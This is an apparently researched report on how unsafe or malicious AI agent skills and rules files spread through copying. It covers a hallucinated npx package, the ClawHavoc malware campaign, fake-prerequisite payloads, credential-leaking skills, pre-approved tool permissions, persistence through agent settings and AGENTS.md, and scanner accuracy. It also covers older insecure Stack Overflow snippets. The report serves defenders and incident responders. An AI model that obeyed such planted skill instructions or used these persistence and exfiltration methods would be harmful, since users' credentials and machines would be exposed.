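# How unsafe agent instructions and configurations spread through copying and forking

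## What agent instructions are and what a copy loses

Agent instructions are text files that direct an AI coding agent, a language model that carries out programming tasks by running commands, editing files and calling tools. The agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it. A skill is a folder of such instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. A rules file contains standing instructions for one project. Developers mostly copy these files from other people's repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their change history), and a copy usually keeps no link to its source. If the author later removes something unsafe from the original, existing copies still contain it.

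On 17 October 2025, a single commit, or saved set of changes, added 47 skills written by a language model to the GitHub repository wshobson/agents. At least two of them, including one named react-modernization, directed agents to run `npx react-codeshift` when updating old code for React, a library for building web interfaces. The program npx downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it. No package called react-codeshift existed. Eriksen (2026) concluded in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that a model had combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Because npm gives an unused name to whoever claims it first, an attacker could have claimed react-codeshift and had their code run wherever an agent followed the instruction.

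Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, claimed the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. By then 237 repositories referred to the name. Most were forks, which are copies of a whole repository that GitHub links to the original. One user had put the skill into more than thirty of their own repositories, somebody had translated it into Japanese, and somebody else had replaced npx with bunx, another program that fetches from the same registry. After the burst of automated downloads that any new package gets on its first day, the empty package drew between one and four downloads a day. Eriksen takes these to be agents following the skill. That is plausible, but the counts don't separate agents from curious people, and the published figures cover less than a week.

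The original no longer contains the mistake. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit dated 7 March, describes a skill that runs the real tool, jscodeshift. Tessl's *react-modernization*, a listing of the file in wshobson/agents, has the same command. The correction probably dates from before 16 February, when Snyk audited a republished copy that already had the new wording. Other copies kept the old command. SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, a registry page for a copy in a different owner's repository, still contains `npx react-codeshift`. The page also provides an install command, so a developer who uses it gets a copy of a copy. On 14 April an automated audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), rated yet another copy safe and classed react-codeshift among "official or community-recognized" packages. By then Eriksen had created the package, so checking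 that it existed would not have revealed the mistake.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and has published it as an open standard, so agents from different companies can use the same skill folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header in YAML, a plain notation for pairs of names and values. The header must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. It may also include a licence, a note on compatibility, a list of pre-approved tools and a catch-all field called `metadata`. An author may put a version number in `metadata`, but nothing ensures that the number changes when the text does, and the standard has no field for where a skill came from. The body follows the header and is free-form Markdown text. The folder may also hold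 scripts, reference documents and templates.

An agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, it places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, the text the model works from. When a request arrives, the model compares it with those descriptions. The react-modernization skill is described as being for upgrading React or moving to its newer style of code, so a request to do either is likely to trigger it. The agent then reads the whole body into the context, and opens the supporting files only if the model determines that it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that this avoids filling the context with material that most tasks never use. An agent can also save space by running a bundled script without reading it, but then the model may never see the code it is executing, and a reviewer who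 reads only SKILL.md will not see it either.

The documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes two further details that matter when dealing with an unsafe skill. Once the agent has loaded a skill, the text stays in the conversation and the agent does not reread the file on later turns, so correcting or deleting the file leaves the old instructions in any session that has already loaded them. Claude Code also runs commands preceded by an exclamation mark while it prepares the skill, and inserts their output before the model receives the text, so the model cannot refuse to run them. A user or an organisation can turn off such commands in most skills with a setting; otherwise, whether a command runs depends on the permission rules.

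Those permissions belong to the user. A skill can therefore run shell commands, reach the network and change files (Seddik, 2026, *Skill Constellations*). An agent will often ask before it does something risky, but the optional `allowed-tools` field in the skill's header can approve actions in advance. An entry such as `Bash(git:*)` approves any command of the version-control program git. In Claude Code the approval lasts until the user's next message, and it applies even in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way. Users can override the field with their own rules that forbid a command or require a prompt, and an organisation can set Claude Code to ignore the field in project and personal skills. Unless someone has done so, anyone who copies a skill also copies its approvals.

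### Rules files and tool configuration

A rules file has even less structure. The most widely shared format, AGENTS.md, is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists the usual contents: the location of the relevant code, the commands to run, the files that need special handling, and the conditions that must be met before a change is complete. CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rules files serve a similar purpose for particular agents.

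AGENTS.md differs from a skill mainly in that agents read the nearest one automatically, without first matching a description to the task. If a project has several, the one closest to the edited file takes precedence, and an explicit user request overrides them all. Agents also try to run the checks the file lists, so an unsafe command among them can affect almost any task in the project, whereas the one in react-modernization had no effect until somebody asked for help with React.

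Configuration files are different again, because the agent's software acts on them and the model may not be involved. Some entries connect the agent to outside tools, often through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. Others list commands that the agent may run without asking. A third kind, which Claude Code calls hooks, runs a command every time a certain event occurs, such as a file edit, whatever the model is doing. Developers can bundle hooks, servers and skills into a plugin. Claude Code loads such a plugin from a project's skills folder only after the user has accepted a trust dialog, which is a stricter rule than the one for `allowed-tools`.

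### Four ways to reuse a file

What a responder can later find out about an unsafe file depends largely on how people came to have it.

| Way of reuse | Origin | Version | Channel for updates | List of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependency | Named in the project's own files | Named, and the project can fix it in place | Yes, through the package manager | Yes for public projects, from their declarations |
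| Fork | On record with the hosting platform | Recoverable from the shared history | Yes, but the fork's owner has to pull the changes in | Yes for public forks |
| Whole-file copy | Lost, unless somebody noted it | Recoverable only by comparison with the source's history | None | None |
| Copy with edits | Lost; similarity can suggest it | Approximate at best | None, and local edits may conflict with a fix | None |

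Software projects normally use libraries through declared dependencies. The project names a package and a version, and a program called a package manager fetches it. When the maintainers publish a repaired version, the package manager can offer it to every project that declared the old one. Seddik contrasts this with skills, which have no dependency graph showing who uses what.

A few arrangements for skills come close to keeping copies up to date. Claude Code can download skills from a user's claude.ai account, including those an employer provides there. It checks for changes about every ten minutes while the user is working, and updates or removes skills mid-session. An organisation that distributed react-modernization this way could repair it for its staff with one edit. But the updates come only from the account, so if the person who uploaded the skill had copied it from GitHub, a correction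 on GitHub would not reach the staff.

When a repository is forked, the platform records the parent, and the shared history includes the version where the two diverged. But forks do not update automatically, and many owners have no reason to look at the parent again. A developer who downloads a repository and uploads it under a new name also loses the platform's record of the parent, even if every file is the same.

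In a whole-file copy, a developer saves the file or its folder into another repository. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, describe the reuse of skills as largely a one-time copy of this kind. The best remaining evidence of the copy's origin is then its bytes. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from those bytes, will match the hash of the version the developer copied, provided that version still exists somewhere. But Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, caution that folders with an identical SKILL.md may hold different scripts, so a matching hash for the instructions does not show that the code beside them is the same.

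Registries sometimes restore part of the missing record. The skills.sh page *react-modernization*, which covers a copy in the ovachiever/droid-tings repository, has a label giving wshobson/agents as the origin. That is more than the SkillsCat page provides for its copy. But the label is on the web page, not in the file, and it gives no version, so readers cannot tell from it whether the copy predates the correction.

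Once the person copying a file edits it, its hash no longer matches the original's. The only remaining evidence of copying is that the two files resemble each other, but they could also resemble each other because both descend from a third.

### How instructions differ from code

Programmers have dealt with copied code for decades, and much of what they learned applies to agent instructions. The bundled scripts are ordinary code, so the usual tools for code work on them, but the prose is harder to deal with.

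No compiler checks agent instructions. A program that refers to a missing library normally fails when somebody builds or runs it, but the name react-codeshift could sit in a skill for three months without causing an error. Destefanis and colleagues note that unclear instructions may lead an agent to do a task wrongly or incompletely without any explicit error. Simple automatic checks catch only some problems. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) lists 26 ways a SKILL.md can depart from recommended practice. Fixed rules could detect five of them, such as excessive length, but a human or model had to interpret the text to detect the other 21. The list concerns quality more than security, but unsafe instructions can be hard to detect for the same reason. Nothing in the form of `npx react-codeshift` marks it as unsafe, so recognizing the danger required knowing what npm contained.

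Instructions written in prose can also keep their effect when reworded. The bunx version of the skill fetched the same package as the npx version, and a translation can change nearly every sentence while leaving the command intact. Eriksen advises maintainers to search their files for "npx react-codeshift", but this would miss the bunx copy, which a search for the package name alone would find. Many unsafe instructions contain no such name. Advice to switch off certificate checks when a download fails can be worded in many ways, in any language, and an agent may act on every version in the same way.

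A model decides at run time whether to load a skill and how to carry it out. In the Claude Code documentation, Anthropic recommends turning any rule that must hold every time into a hook, because the model may stop following a skill partway through a session. Eriksen, by contrast, writes as if an agent runs whatever command it finds. But one agent may run a harmful command, another may detect that the package looks wrong, and a third may never load the skill. Finding an unsafe line in a repository therefore does not prove that it did damage there, and a harmless trial with one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Gao and colleagues argue that a person can spot outdated guidance and work around it, whereas an agent acts on it. They draw the contrast a little too sharply, since a capable model can also spot the discrepancy, but when it fails to, there may be nobody watching who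 could catch the error.

### What a responder has to find out

Somebody who comes across a line like `npx react-codeshift` in a skill has the following questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. Is the instruction a mistake, or did somebody write it to do harm?
2. What became of the copies in older cases, such as insecure code from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, or source files and forks whose originals later received security fixes?
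3. Do people who copy skills and rules files take up later changes?
4. How far has this particular instruction probably spread, and is it still spreading?
5. Where are the copies, including the renamed, translated and reworded ones?
6. Which file did they come from, and which version of it?
7. Who can warn the people holding the copies, and how can the fix reach them?

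## Telling a flawed instruction from a malicious one

A responder should first determine whether the author of an unsafe instruction meant harm, because the answer affects where the copies are likely to be and whom it is safe to contact. Flawed instructions spread when developers copy them in good faith. Developers copied `npx react-codeshift` from wshobson/agents because the skill containing it was useful, and most of them would presumably welcome a correction. Malicious skills often spread because an attacker uploads them in bulk under many names or adds a payload to a copy of someone else's skill. Writing to the maintainer is the obvious first step with a flaw, but if the maintainer is the attacker, the warning gives the attacker time to move the payload elsewhere.

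Many alarming instructions are neither flawed nor malicious. A deployment skill has to use cloud credentials, and a skill for testing a network's defences has to contain attack commands. Surveys differ in how they classify these legitimate capabilities, which is one reason published estimates of the share of bad skills range from 0.16% to 46.8%.

### Surveys that look for flaws

The figure that later papers repeat most often is 26.1%, the share of skills that *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified as containing at least one vulnerability. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132. A rule-based scanner and a set of filters built for language-model input picked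 out 12,847 candidates. A language model then read each candidate in full and judged 8,126 of them vulnerable, which is 26.1% of the 31,132.

The authors sort vulnerabilities into 14 patterns in four categories: prompt injection (text meant to override the agent's other instructions), data exfiltration (sending private data out), privilege escalation (taking more access than the task needs) and supply-chain risks (dependencies or downloads that could bring in harmful code later). Exfiltration patterns appeared in 13.3% of skills and escalation patterns in 11.8%. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for those without.

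The authors state that their survey method cannot reliably separate deliberate malware from careless code, or from a risky habit that may never hurt anyone. It can flag a skill just for leaving a dependency's version open. The authors put 5.2% of skills in a high-severity group whose patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but they assigned severity to each pattern in advance, without judging the individual skill. The high-severity patterns include downloading a remote script and running it, which many ordinary installers do. When two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, they agreed with 86.7% of the flags, and the method had caught 82.5% of the skills they considered vulnerable. None of the 14 patterns covers a command that names a package nobody has created, so the survey could easily have missed react-codeshift.

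In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran skills to see whether they leaked credentials. They drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP in February 2026, then narrowed it to 3,156 candidates by searching for keywords and risky code. They installed each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials. An agent used it three times for its advertised purpose and three times on content with a hidden instruction to reveal the credentials. Reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520 leaked credentials, or 3.1% of the sample. They attributed 437 of these to negligence and 83 to malice.

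Debugging statements that developers had left in their code accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 negligent issues. These statements print a password or access token, which does little harm on the developer's own machine. But an agent reads a program's printed output into its context, and anybody who can question the agent can then ask for the secret. Another 249 issues came from 107 skills with credentials written directly into their files. Even after the original owners had removed such credentials, more than 50 independent forks still contained them. A responder doesn't need to find the copies, though, because the owner can revoke the credential, which makes it useless everywhere.

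The reviewers also classified 1,099 skills that exposed or transmitted credentials in normal use and did not react to the hidden instruction. They judged 907 benign because the documentation declared the transfer and the task required it, as when a skill must send a key to the paid service it queries. They classed 181 as negligent and 11 as malicious. The monitoring tools could not make these distinctions, so people had to compare what each skill did with its purpose.

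### Searches that look for malice

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to count only deliberate attacks. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and used pattern matching and a language model to narrow them to 4,287 candidates. They ran the candidates in isolated containers with fake keys, recording file access and network traffic, and found that 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both independently rated malice at least probable. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

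One of the 157 was a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The team found that 115 of them did something nobody could have inferred from the public description, such as contacting an undeclared network address. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, had published 54.1% of the total. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

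The true number is higher. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks. If that rate holds for all 4,130, they missed about 80. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that the test had not triggered within its 60-second limit, and the researchers did not determine how much of it would have done harm.

The 26.1% is the share of skills in which a language model reading the files flagged something that could cause harm, whether or not anyone intended it. The 157 in 98,380 are skills that misbehaved in a test and that two people agreed were designed to do so. Dividing one figure by the other does not give the share of flawed skills that are malicious, because the collections, dates and standards of proof all differ. Neither figure measures spread. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed identical copies before counting, so a flaw in 200 identical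 files would count once.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test set for scanners, includes a larger collection of real attacks. The researchers started from public reports of malicious skills, added other uploads by the same accounts, and recovered deleted files from Git history. Two reviewers confirmed 703 malicious skills, all from ClawHub. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The skill offers an ordinary service but tells the user or the agent to install a helper program first, and the helper is malware. Only 12 attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals or overriding its other instructions.

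Because the collection started from known incidents, these percentages describe campaigns that people had already noticed. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills. A responder should check the setup instructions first, but an attacker who avoids this pattern is less likely to appear in such a collection.

### ClawHavoc

Many of the attacks on ClawHub, the official registry for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, belong to a campaign known as ClawHavoc. OpenClaw became popular very quickly in early 2026, and anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, when an account called aslaep123 uploaded a supposed trading bot. A few others followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of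 them from hightower6eu.

The security company Koi made the campaign public the next day in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), and its name for the campaign, ClawHavoc, stuck. By 3 February there was a notice on GitHub that the skills were gone, but two days later Antiy could still reach 60 packages from another of the accounts, with 14,285 recorded downloads in total.

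The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, office integrations, video summarisers and similar tools. Many came with 500 to 700 lines of plausible documentation, probably machine-written, with a setup section that listed a helper program as a requirement. The helper stole saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Other skills had malicious code in their own scripts. One fetched weather data as promised but also sent the user's file of API keys to the attacker. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* describes many payloads as visible in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. A reader would have seen the request to install the helper, but would also have had to know that the skill didn't need it.

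Published counts of the campaign differ because people counted different things at different times. Koi first reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 that ClawHub then listed, and SC Media reported that 335 of the 341 seemed to belong to one campaign. On 5 February Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's whole history. By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Antiy's total is probably larger because it includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down.

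The figure "over 1,200" also circulates, but it is so close to Antiy's 1,184 that it is probably the same count, rounded up or slightly extended. Antiy's number is better because Antiy breaks it down by account. Twelve accounts published the packages, and two of them published 90%. Antiy leaves open how the account holders were related, so "one campaign" may be a simplification.

Some later descriptions of the campaign are also imprecise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write at one point in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that it "compromised" 1,184 skills, which suggests that attackers broke into existing ones. In Antiy's account, the attackers registered as developers and uploaded new skills, so there would be no clean originals to restore.

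ClawHub in those weeks was far more dangerous than the registries in the January survey. Koi's first count amounts to 12% of the listed skills, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17%. The January survey, which found 0.16%, did not cover ClawHub. How suspicious a responder should be of a skill therefore depends on which registry it came from and when.

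Once a malicious skill is public, people can also spread it by copying it in good faith. After a malicious trading skill called bybit-trading was reported, maintainers banned its publisher, and a search by name found four remaining forks. The code continued to spread, and Chen and colleagues found one payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. One of the malicious skills they examined was in a GitHub repository called All-skills, in a folder named after one of Antiy's twelve accounts. Whoever assembled that catalog presumably copied the malware along with everything else.

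The same thing happened again in July 2026 on skills.sh, where a malicious skill recorded more than 1.7 million installations, according to Li and colleagues, who cite a report by the security company Zenity. The hosting platforms removed the skill within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies survived in other repositories and in registries that had mirrored the listing. Li and colleagues list this campaign among those that inflated their popularity, so the installation figure is not a count of victims.

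### Why scanner alerts do not settle the question

Most registries now scan skills and publish the results, so a responder will often have a verdict available. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared these verdicts across 238,180 distinct skills from three registries and GitHub. ClawHub reported 46.8% of its skills as suspicious overall, while its individual scanners flagged between 16.7% (Cisco's) and 41.9% (the registry's own). On skills.sh, the three scanners whose results the registry displays each flagged between 3.8% and 13.8% of skills. One of the three, Agent Trust Hub, had passed a copy of react-modernization that contained the invented package.

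The scanners also flag different skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and at least one flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

Guo and colleagues attribute much of this to what each scanner examines. Scanners that look for known malware rarely flag a harmless skill, but they miss attacks written as plausible instructions. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, wrongly flagged only 4 of 4,000 popular benign skills and caught 21.6% of the malicious ones in the full test set. On the 703 real attacks, most of which deliver recognisable malware, it caught 87.9%. Scanners that use a language model to interpret the text catch more, but they also flag harmless skills that install tools or ask for access keys.

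The best scanner in the test caught 98.4% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. At those rates, a scan of the 98,380 skills in the January survey would catch nearly all of the 157 known attacks and raise about 23,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would point to a malicious skill. The exact figure depends on how well the benign skills in the test represent those in the survey, but even a good scanner will mostly flag harmless skills while malicious ones are this rare.

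Counting alerts per repository exaggerates the problem further. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of skills from skills.sh, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill, as did 61.4% of repositories with heavily installed skills. The share is almost inevitably higher for repositories because each can hold many skills. If each skill independently has a probability *p* of being flagged, a repository with *n* skills has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one flagged skill. With *p* at 19.3%, that is 47% for three skills and 99% for twenty. Real alerts cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a large catalog will nearly always contain a flagged skill, and we can infer very little about its maintainer from that.

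The same researchers then tested whether the surrounding project could explain the alerts. They took 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged a skill, and had a model compare each skill with the documentation and some of the code in its repository. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers checked a random 20 by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign.

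This is good evidence that most alerts are false, but weaker evidence about any particular skill. The model read no more than three code files per repository, and the authors acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. They also had to leave out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare. A deployment skill makes sense beside the software it deploys, but copying it into a catalog of unrelated skills removes that context, so a responder may need to find the source before judging the copy.

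### Deciding what an instruction is

The decision depends mainly on three things: what the instruction does, whether the skill's task requires it, and who gains from it.

| Verdict | Evidence that settles it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The documentation declares the behaviour, the task requires it, and data goes only to the service that the task involves | Leave the copies alone; narrow any permissions that are wider than the task needs |
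| Flaw | The instruction puts users at risk without benefiting its author, and the file's history points to an ordinary mistake | Tell the maintainer, have the source corrected, and trace the copies; revoke any exposed credential at once |
| Malice | The skill does harm that it hides or misdescribes, to the benefit of whoever controls the payload | Report it to the registry and not to the publisher; keep a copy as evidence; check the account's other uploads; treat machines that ran it as compromised |

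A test run with fake credentials can provide strong evidence of malice if the credentials are sent somewhere the skill doesn't disclose. A run with no suspicious behavior is much weaker evidence that the skill is harmless, because the 60-second tests failed to trigger a lot of code. A scanner alert is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove malice. Neither does resemblance to a known malicious skill, since a related skill may not contain the payload.

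A skill's name doesn't help distinguish a flawed instruction from a malicious one. Chen and colleagues describe a carelessly written skill called google-workspace that prints access tokens, and Guo and colleagues describe another skill with the same name that installs malware through a fake prerequisite.

The wording of an instruction may not show whether it is flawed or malicious either. `npx react-codeshift` looks much like a fake prerequisite, because it tells an agent to fetch and run an unfamiliar program. The evidence that it was a mistake came from context. Nobody owned the package, so nobody stood to gain, and the line had arrived in a batch of 47 skills written by a model. If an attacker had claimed the package name, the unchanged file would have delivered malware even though its author meant no harm. A responder should therefore judge the instruction and whatever it fetches separately,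 and check again if the package, the link or an abandoned source repository gets a new owner.

Comparing a copy with its source, if the source is available, can show who is responsible for a harmful line. If the line is in both, the source needs to be investigated. If it is only in the copy, the original author is probably innocent, and the question is why whoever edited the copy added it. None of these surveys reports how often attackers plant payloads in copies of legitimate skills.

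Deleting a malicious skill's file may not end the attack. Guo and colleagues found one that added a command to the agent's settings, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if nobody used the skill again. Li and colleagues warn that a skill can also write instructions into AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Anyone who ran such a skill should inspect those files and replace every credential it could have reached.

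Sometimes the evidence is not enough to tell whether a skill is flawed or malicious. It is then safer to contain the skill as though it were malicious, but publicly describe it only as unsafe. Replacing a few credentials unnecessarily does little harm, whereas a false accusation can damage an honest maintainer whose help the responder will need to reach people who have copies.

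## Tracing insecure Stack Overflow code into apps and repositories

Researchers had studied the spread of insecure copied code for years before skills existed. Much of their work concerns Stack Overflow, where questions and answers often include short pieces of code, or snippets. A developer who pastes a snippet into a project, like one who copies a skill, isn't notified if someone later corrects the original. The best-known counts of these copies depend heavily on how the researchers decided which snippets were insecure and how closely code had to resemble a snippet to count as a copy.

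### From Stack Overflow to 1.3 million apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues looked for Stack Overflow code in Android apps. They downloaded every post on the site as of March 2016, kept those tagged as Android-related, and extracted the snippets that called a security library, for example to encrypt data or open a secure connection. This gave them 4,019 snippets, or 3,834 after removing exact duplicates.

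Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers by hand, and a third helped settle disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it was plainly so, for example because it had a hard-coded encryption key, used a broken cipher or accepted any certificate. They counted code as secure if it fell short of best practice but was not easy to exploit, if its safety depended on a value the developer would supply, or if it called a security library for an unrelated purpose. Even by this lenient standard, 420 snippets (31%) were insecure.

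The researchers then trained a classifier on the labelled snippets. It classified each snippet by its words and symbols, without analysing what the code did. In the best of five test rounds, it classed 72 snippets as insecure, of which 65 were, and missed another 19 insecure ones. When the researchers applied it to all 3,834 snippets, it classed 1,161 as insecure.

Android apps are distributed in compiled form, so the team could not simply search them for the text of a snippet. They converted snippets and apps into a common format and, for each method (a named block of code), drew a graph of which instructions used data from which others. They reduced each graph to a list of counts, one list *x* for the snippet and one list *y* for the app, and measured the similarity as

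J = Σ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / Σ max(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

A match required J to be at least 0.91. If a snippet's counts were (4, 2) and an app's were (5, 2), J would be 6/7, or 0.86, and the pair would fail. One extra instruction can therefore cause a copy of a very short snippet to be missed. The app's method also had to contain every constant and security-library method that appeared in the snippet. About a quarter of the snippets were too incomplete or garbled to convert.

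Of 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play, 200,672 (15.4%) contained at least one of the security-related snippets. Of those, 196,403 (97.9%) contained an insecure one, which is 15.0% of all the apps.

The 97.9% is a share of apps, not of copied snippets, and it leaves out much harmless code. Fischer and colleagues also found 506,922 apps with a snippet they had classed as secure, mostly code that had nothing to do with security. Including those apps in the denominator would lower the share with an insecure snippet to at most 39%. The 15.0% would not change, but most of it comes from a single snippet, which matched 180,388 apps. All the other insecure snippets together matched 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those studied.

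### A certificate check that accepts everything

The snippet that matched so many apps switches off a check on encrypted connections. When an app connects to a server, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. A part of the app called the trust manager should confirm that a recognised authority issued the certificate, and raise an error if not. In Java, the method that does this is `checkServerTrusted`, and the insecure version of it is empty:

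```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {}
```

The method is empty, so it never raises an error and the app accepts any certificate. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi could impersonate the real server with a certificate they made themselves and read whatever the app sends, including passwords. The developer is unlikely to notice, because the app works normally and the connection error that led them to Stack Overflow is gone.

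Commenters had warned about this snippet. Fischer and colleagues found that snippets with security warnings turned up in more apps than snippets without them. Popular posts probably attract both warnings and copying, but the warnings evidently did not deter many people.

The usual matching method does not work on this snippet, because an empty method has an empty graph. The researchers therefore counted any empty method with one of three names as a match. But Java requires every trust manager to have methods with those names, so two developers who independently decided to skip the check would write almost identical code. A match is therefore good evidence that the app has the weakness, but very poor evidence that its developer copied the code. Since this snippet accounts for 92% of the affected apps, the study is much better evidence of how common insecure code was in Android apps than of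 how much of it came from Stack Overflow.

### C++ files that name their source

*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) had better evidence of the code's origin. Some developers put the address of a Stack Overflow post in a comment beside the code they took from it, and the SOTorrent data set lists the GitHub files that contain such links. The researchers extracted 72,483 snippets from the C++ answers that at least one GitHub file linked to.

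Many of the 72,483 snippets were duplicates, because SOTorrent stores a post's code again whenever somebody edits the post, even if only the text has changed. After grouping exact duplicates, the researchers had 2,056 distinct snippets. They reviewed one from each group and confirmed 99 as vulnerable, in 69 answers. That is 4.8% of the distinct snippets, whereas dividing by 72,483 would give a misleading 0.14%.

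One of the 99 generates a random string but writes one character past the end of the space set aside for it. Others were harder to judge. The three reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and a larger group settled disputed cases by majority vote. The most common label was "bad coding practices", which covers code that may not be exploitable by itself.

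The paper counted 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers. Its abstract describes these as 2,859 GitHub projects that reused the vulnerable snippets, but a file can link to an answer without containing the snippet, and the link does not show which version of the answer the file's author used. Verdi and colleagues searched the linked files for characteristic sequences of keywords and found 287 that seemed to contain a flaw. They inspected these files and found the flaw corrected in 34 and uncorrected in 253. For one type of flaw, an infinite loop, they found 1,539 links and confirmed four cases.

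The count of 253 vulnerable files is also uncertain. To test their search method, the researchers checked 296 linked files by hand, up to five for each answer, and found vulnerable code in 252. It is hard to see how so small a sample could contain nearly as many vulnerable files as the full search found. The search also missed copies that don't link to the post, and in a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users that the paper cites, about half had copied code without crediting the post. The study shows that vulnerable C++ snippets reached at least a few hundred files, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the total.

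### Many copies of the same answer

Even when a developer did copy from Stack Overflow, there may be no single post to trace the code to. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019; not the Chen and colleagues who studied leaked credentials) looked for security code that appeared repeatedly on the site. They used a clone detector, a program that finds similar code, to sort 8,690 snippets into groups, and then labelled the snippets by hand. Of the 953 groups that concerned security, 587 contained only secure code, 326 only insecure code, and 40 both.

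The largest insecure group was 32 versions of the certificate check that accepts everything. The askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers as solutions. One answer included a warning and six had a comment about the danger, but the other 25 had no warning. Correcting one of these posts would have left 31 others for developers to copy.

Some of the repetition came from users who reused their own answers. One high-reputation user had posted nine insecure snippets, but the researchers found no sign that this person meant to mislead anyone. Stack Overflow awards reputation points when other users vote for an answer, so posting the same code under several questions can earn more points. In a sample of these repeats, nearly half contained code that did not directly answer the question.

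Votes and views did not help readers avoid insecure answers. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also averaged about twice as many views. That difference was significant, but the effect was negligible in size, because when individual posts were compared, the insecure post had more views only slightly more often than the secure one. A few very popular insecure posts probably raised the averages.

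The safer conclusion is that an answer's popularity was almost useless as a guide to its security. Acceptance by the asker was no better, since 45% of accepted answers were insecure, the same share as for all answers in the study. The share was somewhat lower, at 34%, for answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points. There is little reason to expect stars or installation counts to be better guides to a skill's safety.

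### From a match to a copy

Two pieces of code can also match because both came from a third source. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think Stack Overflow is the likely source because it is so popular and because snippets with more views matched more apps. That correlation is weak evidence, because when many developers have the same problem, more of them will read about it and more will write similar code, whether or not they copy.

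Snippets from questions matched 198,347 apps, while snippets from answers matched only 40,786. People who ask questions usually post code they already have, so some of the matching apps may be where the snippets came from.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traces one flaw through several sources. The flaw occurs in a few lines of JavaScript that serve a folder's files over the web. The code adds the path a visitor requests to the folder's path without checking for `../`, which means "go up one folder". A visitor can therefore use it to read files elsewhere on the server.

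The oldest copy found was posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's snippet-sharing service. Mozilla's developer documentation contained another from 2015 until a correction in 2022. The code reached Stack Overflow in late 2015, on a page that has since had more than 758,000 views, and several programming courses taught it. Readers of the Gist pointed out the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the code and declared it safe, probably because they used a web browser or the download program curl, which normally remove `../` before sending a request. A project with this flaw could have got it from any of these sources.

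Shared libraries can also inflate a count. A compiled Android app includes its libraries, and a match inside a library counts the same as one in the developer's own code. If the author of a popular advertising library had pasted in an insecure snippet, thousands of apps would match because of one act of copying. Correcting that library could fix all of them once their developers updated it.

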